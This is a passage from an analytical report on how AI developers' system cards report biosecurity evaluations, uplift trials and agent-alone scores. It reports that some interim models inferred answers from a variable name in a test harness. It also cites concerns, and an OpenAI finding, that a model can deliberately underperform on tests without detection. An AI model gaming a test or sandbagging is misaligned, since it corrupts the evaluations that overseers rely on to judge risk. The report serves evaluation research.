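OpenAI's cards are harder to compare than they look. Between June and July, OpenAI changed the level of concern for a protein-prediction task from 50% to 30%, and for a DNA-design task from 80% to 90%, without flagging either change. The models scored far below all four figures, so the changes did not affect whether any model reached the level of concern. OpenAI also relabeled a human baseline for the protocol questions, calling 54% the experts' consensus in its deep research card and the 80th percentile of experts in the July and September cards. It does not report how much time the scientists who set this baseline had, or whether they could search the web.

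The treatment of refusals matters more, because one of Astra's results depends on it. Let $c$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $r$ the share it refuses. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, while SecureBio, in its outside tests, drops the refused questions:

$$\text{OpenAI's adjusted score} = c + r, \qquad \text{SecureBio's} = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

On 60 unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% before adjustment and 90% after it, which corresponds to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals counted as correct. SecureBio's method, which excludes refusals, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above OpenAI's 80% threshold, but the raw score is below it. OpenAI's method always gives a score at least as high as SecureBio's, which makes it the more cautious choice for a safety decision. But a reader who sees only "90%" could easily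 mistake it for a measure of what the model knows.

### Tools in tests without people

OpenAI lists the software available to the model for only two of the four tests it now uses for Critical capability. That software includes Python and, in one test, web search.

Even a full description can leave doubt about what hardware a model used. OpenAI's July card lists a container (an isolated computing environment) with a graphics processor for one of the prediction tasks. The September card lists an ordinary processor, and 1,100 test sequences instead of 1,000. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, is 0.529 in both cards, and Astra's is 0.528. The two models nearly tied, but Astra used a weaker machine if the hardware changed between their runs and not just the description.

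A harness can also reveal information about the answers. On the protein-prediction task, the model had to pick out the working candidates from a group of five without being told that there was always exactly one. OpenAI found that some interim versions of its models had inferred this from the name of a variable in the test environment. If only the exact selection earns credit, random guessing among the 31 possible selections succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that knows there is one right answer would succeed 20% of the time, two-thirds of the 30% threshold, without using any biological knowledge. OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts, because the scores alone could not have revealed it, and has retired the test.

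OpenAI describes an agent much more fully than this in the cybersecurity chapter of the Astra card. For one assessment, it specifies the harness (Codex, its software for coding agents), the reasoning setting, the web access and a limit of 64 subagents (copies of the agent that work on parts of the job). It also reports what the agent received at the start, how many hours the agent worked, and that the supervising experts could not contribute ideas. The description takes up only a few short paragraphs, and the same level of detail would answer most of the open questions about the novice trial of ChatGPT agent.

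Whether the harness matters depends on the task. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which lets the model run code and keep track of a long job, and also published some scores without it. On a set of very specialised biology questions, the model scored about 68% either way. These tools add little when the task is to answer one question, but this may well not hold for a 16-hour planning task.

### Expert opinion and simulation

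In July, OpenAI reported SecureBio's conclusion that GPT-5.6 could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio wrote of "meaningful expert uplift" and added that the model still needed human input because of its limited judgement. The finding came from SecureBio's virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians, who had used a helpful-only version. They are well placed to judge, but nobody did the same work without the model, so they estimated the uplift rather than measuring it.

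OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI again rated the new models High for biology and chemistry. Scores were slightly lower on the tests for High capability and slightly higher on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz worries that a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which would make any agent-alone score less reliable. OpenAI had found in September that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to.

 

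*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card on two newer exercises that bear more directly on what an agent adds. In the first, the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run several weeks of harmless laboratory work in simulation. The agent designed the experiment, operated the instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no steering once a run had started. OpenAI writes that it has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on this test. But no person takes part, so the exercise measures autonomy, which is relevant to the part of the Critical threshold about work without human intervention.

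In the second, two leading experts in pandemic science used a helpful-only model to look for ideas about novel threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, and judged the model weak at generating such ideas. This design tests what the model produces without expert prompting, but it is a poor substitute for observing actual novices because the experts still use their own knowledge to judge the answers. They may dismiss an answer that a novice would pursue, or notice one that a novice would miss.

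Outside testers also need time to run a trial with participants. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists access on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, updated versions on 6 November and a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. A schedule like this leaves time for question sets and a few days of expert probing, but hardly enough to recruit, train and grade two arms of participants.

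The Institute's list shows only that neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had reported a trial by July 2025, and it is too old to show what they did in 2026. Other groups have given participants Google's models. Zhang's trial included Gemini Deep Research but produced no separate result for that agent.

### Two standards and the gap between them

STREAM is a checklist that readers can use to grade the chemical and biological sections of system cards. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

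Several of STREAM's questions apply directly to agents. Developers should give the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, and describe the elicitation methods in enough detail. They should report the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions, such as with and without a tool. If people provide a baseline, developers should describe who the participants were, how the organisers drew out their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers should also report which results would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered these in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before release.

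However, the formal checklist covers only tests of models alone, and an appendix gives only preliminary guidance for uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as an example of valuable evidence whose worth may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for trials with people in any field, based on five principles. Four come from a standard framework in social science and cover whether a study measures the right thing, whether the treatment caused the difference, how far the result generalises and whether the statistics support it. The fifth is transparency. The paper lists details that trials often omit, including the model version, prompts and settings, interface design, usage policies, compliance monitoring and departures from the original plan. Because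 outsiders can't inspect a closed model, the paper treats logs, prompts and metadata as the main basis for repeating a trial.

The guidelines warn that an AI system may raise scores through fluency or length without improving the ability the trial is meant to measure. This warning is particularly relevant to deep-research systems. The guidelines also advise treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, which readers can't identify if the developer doesn't report the harness and usage limits.

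### What a reader needs to know

Judging by the two standards and the trials so far, readers seem to need nine items to interpret a treatment arm with an agent: the model version, the tools, the harness, the time and usage limits, the safeguards, the participants' training, logs of what they delegated, the control arm's tools, and the agent's score when it does the same task alone.

These items depend on one another. Suppose two trials both report an uplift of 20 points from the same model. In one, participants had two hours' training and unlimited runs, and the agent alone would have scored 5 points below them. In the other, they had no training and three runs a day, and the agent alone would have scored 30 points above them. The first result is probably close to the most such participants could achieve with that system. The second is a low estimate that could rise a great deal with practice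 or a subscription that allowed more runs.

The table applies the list to two cards each from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has no column for Google DeepMind because the Institute's list includes no trial from that developer to assess. "Partly" means the developer gave some relevant information but left out something that could change the interpretation.

| Item | Claude Opus 4, planning trial (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent, novice trial (July 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview, virology trial (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, biology tests (September 2026) |
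|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Tools | reported | reported | partly | partly |
| Harness | partly | partly | absent | partly |
| Time and usage limits | partly | partly | partly | absent |
| Safeguards | reported | reported | reported | reported |
| Participant training | reported | reported | absent | no participants |
| Delegation logs | absent | absent | absent | no participants |
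| Control-arm tools | partly | reported | partly | no control arm |
| Agent-alone score | absent | absent | reported | reported |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. Anthropic gets "reported" for training in the Opus 4 trial because it disclosed that participants received no guidance on tools. That disclosure is informative, even though giving no guidance is not good elicitation. "Basic internet access" for the control arm gets only "partly" because it doesn't specify whether participants saw AI-written answers in their search results. All three trials get "partly" for limits because the developers gave the hours but not the number of agent runs participants could make.

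Developers report safeguards best, probably because their own policies require them to distinguish what a model can do from what the product allows. They report delegation worst, and neither company published even a summary of it for these trials. In June 2026, Anthropic named the tools its Mythos 5 teams had but still did not describe how the partners divided the work with the agent.

Anthropic disclosed less about tools and training in April 2026 than in May 2025, but the April card is the only one of the four that includes both a group of participants and a score for an agent doing the same task alone. For Astra, OpenAI reported only the agent's results.

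Developers could fill these gaps in a few sentences. For example, a developer could write that participants used one unchanged helpful-only version of the agent in the public app, with search and code execution, and could start up to 20 runs a day of at most 40 minutes each. It could add that all participants had two hours of training and that the control arm used the same laptops with AI answers blocked. It could also report that the median participant sent 14 requests and took three-quarters of the final text from the agent. These details are invented, but details of this kind would not help anyone make a weapon.

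### What developers can reasonably withhold

Some secrecy is justified. An attacker can learn which steps matter from a published task or rubric, and could learn which mistakes to avoid from a list of the errors that ruined participants' plans. Even a general finding can draw attention to an idea that few people had considered. OpenAI gave this last reason, a good one, for withholding the specific findings of its two pandemic experts.

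The argument covers only a small part of the nine items. It is strongest for raw delegation logs, which contain the participants' questions and the agent's answers. It also covers any prompts in the harness designed to draw out dangerous material, and the exact safeguard settings, which could help someone get around the safeguards. The name of a specialised biological software tool might point towards a method, but the developer can still say what general kind of tool it is.

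The argument for secrecy doesn't apply to time limits, hours of training, the control arm's internet access or whether the developer froze the model version. An attacker gains nothing from learning that participants had 16 hours. Counts from the logs, such as requests per person or the share of text that came from the agent, are also safe to publish. A very high agent-alone score might attract attention, but developers already publish many such scores. In the passage Turner quotes about the two experts, OpenAI doesn't say how long they spent or what tools the model had, though its reason for secrecy applies to neither.

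Developers may also withhold details for reasons other than security. A harness can be a trade secret, and participants have a right to privacy. Both reasons are legitimate, but developers should not present either as a security reason.

For details that really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. The statement could confirm that the rubric matched the threat, that both arms worked under the conditions described and that the counts agree with the logs. To confirm these things, the body would need access to the trial itself. SecureBio publishes its methods and checks its work against a transparency standard for outside evaluators, but for OpenAI it examined the model. Even a thorough test of a model cannot confirm what participants in the developer's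 own trial had on their screens.

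## When the trial measures the agent and not the person

The agent-alone score, the last of the nine items, lets a reader split a trial's uplift into two parts. For one task, let $P$ be the average score of people with only the internet, $A$ the agent's score when nobody helps it, and $T$ the average score of people who have the agent. Then

$$T - P = (A - P) + (T - A)$$

where $A - P$ is the agent's lead over an unaided person, and $T - A$ is what the person adds to the agent's work or takes away from it.

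Suppose that $P = 30$, $A = 70$ and $T = 60$. The uplift of 30 points is the agent's 40-point lead minus the 10 points lost when people use it. If the agent alone scored 45 and $P$ and $T$ stayed the same, the uplift would still be 30, but 15 points would come from the agent's lead and 15 from the people.

A two-arm trial measures only $P$ and $T$, which are 30 and 60 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two cases however many people take part. The difference matters for safeguards. With the stronger agent, someone could score 70 with a single request, by pasting in the brief and handing in the result, so limiting the number of requests per user would achieve little. With the weaker agent, half the gain depends on the volunteers' knowledge and effort, so the result may not carry over to people who know less or give up sooner.

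### Two splits from published scores

Zhang published all three scores for the pathogen test. Novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, and the average model alone scored 41.1%. The average model accounts for 30.7 points of the 30.9-point uplift, and the novices added 0.2. If $A$ is the best model's score instead of the average, the novices' contribution is the same or lower.

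Anthropic's virology trial with Mythos Preview allows a rougher split. Participants with access to the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the agent alone averaged 4.0. Anthropic published the control arm's number only in a chart, but *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a page on an unofficial wiki, gives it as 11.6. If that is right, access to the model reduced participants' failures by 7.3, while the agent alone had 7.6 fewer than the control arm, so the participants added 0.3 failures to the agent's result. The wiki also gives 6.5 failures for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic's text gives 6.6, so its author may have read the numbers off the chart.

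The difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The standard deviation of the failure counts was probably about one, judging by what Anthropic disclosed about their spread. With 12 people and five runs, that gives a margin of roughly one failure either way. The agent also had more tools when it worked alone. If those tools saved it one failure, the participants improved on the agent they had, which lacked those tools, by 0.7 failures. It is therefore unknown whether the participants helped or hurt the agent's performance, even in the trial that comes closest to measuring their effect.

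### Is the agent's score a floor?

A participant can always hand in the agent's output unchanged, so it seems that people with an agent can't do worse than the agent alone, which would make $A$ a floor for $T$. This argument is attractive to developers because it would let them skip the participants and still know the least that a user would achieve.

The floor holds if participants have the same agent with the same tools and time, pass on the whole task, meet no refusals, and change the result only for the better on balance. The last of these conditions becomes harder to meet as agents improve. Let $a$ be the share of decisions that the agent gets right, $h$ the share of those that the person spoils, and $r$ the share of the agent's errors that she repairs. The team's score is

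$$T = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,r$$

which is at least $a$ only if

$$\frac{r}{h} \ge \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A hypothetical participant makes 10% of the agent's right decisions wrong, corrects 20% of its wrong ones, and would score 30% with only the internet.

| Agent alone | Person with agent | Person's part | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | +5 | 25 |
| 70% | 69% | −1 | 39 |
| 90% | 83% | −7 | 53 |

She repairs errors and spoils right answers at the same rates in every row. She helps the mediocre agent but harms the good one, because a good agent leaves her fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. To break even with the best agent, she would have to repair errors at nine times the rate at which she spoils right answers. The uplift still more than doubles as the agent improves, so the organisers of a two-arm trial would see no sign that she was making the good agent's results worse.

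Experiments outside biosecurity show the same pattern. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. A two-arm uplift trial can detect only augmentation.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI outperformed people alone by a Hedges' $g$ of 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. Like Cohen's $d$, Hedges' $g$ expresses a difference in standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two when the person was stronger, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations lost ground on decisions but gained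 on creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

Newer systems apparently have not closed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the agents found 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but they fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

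Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. Most researchers in the wider field, like most organisers of uplift trials, never measured $A$. The comparison is also slightly biased against the teams, because each team is compared with the higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores, and the higher score is likely to have benefited from luck. If person, AI and team were all equally good and each score rested on 25 observations, the team would appear to lose by about 0.11 on average. This bias is too small to explain the whole gap, and it shrinks when either the person or the AI is clearly stronger.

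These experiments cover very different tasks, and few resemble writing a 16-hour plan with an agent, but they suggest that a trial's format matters. Answering a quiz mostly means deciding which answer is right, and people tend to do worse than the AI at that. Writing a plan is closer to creating content. The two splits above fit this distinction only loosely, since the novices matched the average model on one quiz and the biologists roughly matched the agent on a protocol.

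Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Nobody assigned the experiments to one arrangement or the other, so the division of labour may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one, because a person adds something only where she is right and the agent is wrong. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out, people and AI may rely on the same literature and assumptions, in which case they will often be wrong about the same things. A novice who checks an agent's report by searching the web is an extreme case, because she is reading pages the agent has already read.

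Another weakness of the floor argument is that agent-alone runs still involve skilled people. For its automated tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview purpose-built harnesses, studied where the model failed and rewrote the prompts to fix those failures. It then reported the highest score from several versions of the model. A novice who types one vague line into an app gets none of this, so her score can fall below $A$ even if she submits the model's answer unchanged.

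$A$ is best read as the score of someone who delegates the whole task and has an expert write the request. A trial may have no such participant, but an attacker could learn to write good requests with practice or copy one from somebody else. For a safety decision, a developer should therefore use the higher of $T$ and $A$.

### Agent-only tests in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic now publishes several agent-only tests alongside its work with human participants. In two long-form virology tasks, which it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, an agent has to design a complex process from beginning to end. The highest possible score is 1, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.

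| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Mythos 5 was a stronger model than Mythos Preview but scored lower on both tasks. Anthropic attributes the drop on Task 1 to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earn points on the rubric, rather than to lower capability. A user might recover those points by asking for every step in detail. The human part of the uplift would then be positive even though the user had contributed no biology.

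Anthropic gives no scores for people on these tasks, with or without the model. The results show how well the agent does against a fixed mark, but not how much better it does than an unaided person. A score of 0.81 would be unremarkable if biologists with a search engine scored 0.75, but alarming if they scored 0.30.

The RNA design task does have human scores. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given it to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They received RNA sequences with measurements of an unnamed property and had two to three hours to predict the property for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Claude models got the same task with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and eight attempts each. The sequences are unpublished, so an agent couldn't have found the answers online or in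 its training data.

Mythos 5's average design score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and its average prediction score was above the 90th. One of its eight attempts also produced a better design than any of the 57 people did, but this is weaker evidence than the averages. If the eight attempts and the 57 people were all equally good, one of the agent's attempts would still rank first about 12% of the time ($8/65$). The averages place the agent, working alone, among specialists whom a company would compete to hire.

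Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the 57 had help from AI. Those who took the test in 2018 could not have had much, but later test-takers might have. If some did, the human scores mix $P$ and $T$, and the agent's lead over unaided specialists is probably larger than it looks.

If a user delegates everything and makes a good request, the tests give a fair idea of the quality of the result. But they leave out most of what depends on the user. The organisers choose a goal they know to be achievable and describe it precisely, whereas a person acting alone may choose an unworkable one, as some biologists did in Anthropic's trial on novel threats. The agent may then develop the bad idea very competently. An agent-only test also doesn't measure intent, since the agent works on the task because a tester told it to. It therefore can't show how many people would want to do such a thing and would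 keep wanting to after months of failure.

Anthropic tested one form of persistence in a variant of the RNA task, giving each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and 24 hours of tool use. Mythos 5 improved on almost every measure, and Mythos 5.1 on all of them. But the grades in those reports came from measurements that Dyno already had. Anyone working on a new problem would have to make the measurements in a laboratory before the agent could learn from them or anyone could know which of eight designs was best.

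Agent-only tests also leave out physical work, which held back most of Active Site's novices. Ho and Berg (2025) made this criticism of both written trials and question sets in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and thought that answering the most sceptical experts would probably require laboratory trials. Machines may take over some of the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three laboratory checks in which scripts written by an AI model correctly operated a liquid-handling robot, though somebody still had to own the robot, load it and notice if it jammed.

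### Designs that separate the parts

Adding an agent-alone arm is the cheapest way to separate the agent's contribution to the uplift from the participants'. The organisers give the agent the participants' brief, word for word, with the same tools and time limit, and mix its output with the participants' work before grading. They don't have to recruit anyone, but they must pay experts to grade more plans, and each run of a helpful-only agent may produce a dangerous document that they must store securely. More runs with an expertly written prompt would show how much the wording of the request matters.

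Measuring the human part precisely still takes more people. In the example with a 30-point uplift and a 10-point loss, the loss is a third of the uplift, and measuring an effect a third as large with the same relative precision takes nine times as many observations. The organisers can run the agent so often that $A$ has almost no error, which removes half of the noise. That leaves

$$n_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{10}\right)^2 n = 4.5\,n$$

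so a treatment arm of 12 people would have to grow to 54.

Organisers could also assign people at random to fixed levels of delegation. One group would type a single request and hand in the result, another would edit the agent's draft, another could ask only narrow questions, and the last would work however they liked. Comparing the groups would then show how much each way of working helps. With a control arm, that makes five groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two of them, a trial needs about 63 people in each, or 315 in all. The stricter significance threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends raises the total to about 535. Testing whether delegation helps novices more than experts would take about four times as many people, according to the same guidelines. The trial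 would also lose some realism, because people who have to hand in work they consider wrong may quietly correct it.

Limiting messages is a simpler version of the same idea. Some participants could send one message, some five and some 25. If the groups scored 52, 58 and 60, a few rounds of steering would help and further rounds would add little. Organisers can fit one trend through all the groups, so they need fewer people than they would to compare the groups separately. However, people with a tight limit will pack more into each message, and a badly worded one will hurt their results more than it would in real life.

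Random limits on model use would show whether the amount of use affects the result, which ordinary usage records can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* takes the fact that heavier users in Active Site's trial did no better as evidence against a simple relationship between the two, but those participants chose how much to use the models.

Another option needs no new participants. After the trial, the organisers could take each person's first message, give it to a fresh copy of the agent and let the agent finish without further help. If $A'$ is the average score of these runs, the human part splits again:

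$$T - A = (A' - A) + (T - A')$$

Suppose the agent scores 70 with the official brief and 50 with the participants' own first messages, and the participants finish with 60. Their weak requests lowered the score by 20 points, and their later steering raised it by 10. Training in how to write a request would then help far more than training in how to check the answer. The method works only for participants who begin by handing over the whole task. A first message that only asks what a term means is not useful to replay.

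Logs of who made each decision would explain the scores. Before the trial, the organisers would list the choices that matter in the task, such as the overall approach, the main source and the response to a known problem. Two readers would then read each participant's messages and drafts and record whether the person or the agent made each choice, and whether it was right. This would give direct estimates of how often people spoil good decisions and correct bad ones. If each reader spent three minutes per decision, 40 participants with 30 decisions each would take the two readers 120 hours in total. Both readers would have to be experts whom the developer trusts with dangerous material. Logs alone also can't show what would have happened if the person had kept the agent's choice.

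Asking participants is easier but less reliable. In Zhang's trial, only 12% of the people with models named error detection as the most useful kind of help, and more of them chose explanations or finding information. But the statistical analysis suggested that correcting major errors was a more likely source of the gains than explanation or research. Zhang also had to infer from style how much of the writing came from the models, which a log would have recorded. Answers from the treatment arm were about 38 words longer, contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear, which suggested that participants had often pasted in the models' text.

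### Do trials with people become redundant?

The case for dropping human trials gets stronger as agents improve. In the invented example above, the person contributed 5 of the 25 points of uplift with the weakest agent. With the strongest agent, the person only reduced the agent's 60-point lead. If this is the trend, participants mainly add noise and delay, and an inexperienced group may make a dangerous system look safer than it is. A developer can also repeat an agent-alone test on every new version within days, under identical conditions.

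Zhang's virology results show how quickly a human trial can become outdated. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with 2025 models. By June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test by itself. The comparison is rough because Zhang used only 60 questions and Anthropic may have used a different selection. Still, we can estimate without recruiting new participants that someone who copied the newer model's answers would probably have led the control arm by about 50 points, instead of 23.

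Defenders of human trials reply that $A$ measures what an agent can do for its testers. People ask poor questions, overrule good advice and misjudge the output they receive, and nothing in the research on human-AI teams suggests that this will change. Anthropic, which has more experience with both methods than most, partly agrees, and wrote in September that automated tests were "necessary but not sufficient" for judging its Mythos-class models.

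Much of this dispute depends on which threshold a developer is testing. High capability and CB-1 are about helping people with basic training, so the relevant quantity is $T - P$ for novices. A high agent-alone score on written tasks is reason enough to add safeguards without waiting for a trial, but a low score doesn't justify leaving them out, because a person may add what the agent lacks, as in the example where an agent that scored 45 helped people reach 60. Both thresholds also concern making a weapon, which includes laboratory work that no agent-alone test on a computer can cover, so a developer that wants to show that its model does not help novices still needs to test it with them.

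An agent-alone score is more informative for CB-2, which is about replacing a scarce expert. If an agent matches world-leading specialists by itself, a team that lacks one can use its output. The floor argument is also safer for such a team than for a novice, because the team has the money to hire someone who writes good requests and enough scientific training to know when to leave the agent's answer unchanged. Anthropic already says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. But those tasks are parts of a project, while the threshold covers the whole project, and Anthropic calls the RNA task a necessary but insufficient indicator. The crop exercise, in which generalists kept up with specialists, was closer to the threshold's wording, which refers to a team using the model.

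*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also says that many such thresholds refer to increasing people's abilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the people in the comparison have AI. An agent that performs as well as an unaided specialist may perform far worse than a specialist who uses that agent. Anthropic has settled this for CB-2 by comparing its models with the tools of 2023. That baseline gets harder to measure every year because no one can recruit a specialist who has only those tools and has never learned anything from a newer one.

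On written tasks, it makes sense to test the agent alone at every release and repeat a trial with people from time to time, mainly to measure $T - A$. Ho and Berg suggested intervals of about six months for laboratory trials, and METR later suggested the same. In between, a developer could add the last measured gap to each new agent-alone score, but should expect the estimate to drift. Someone who raises the score of an agent from 50 to 55 may lower the score of a better agent from 90 to 83, where the old gap would predict 95. For a decision about safeguards, overestimating the team's score is at least an error on the side of caution.
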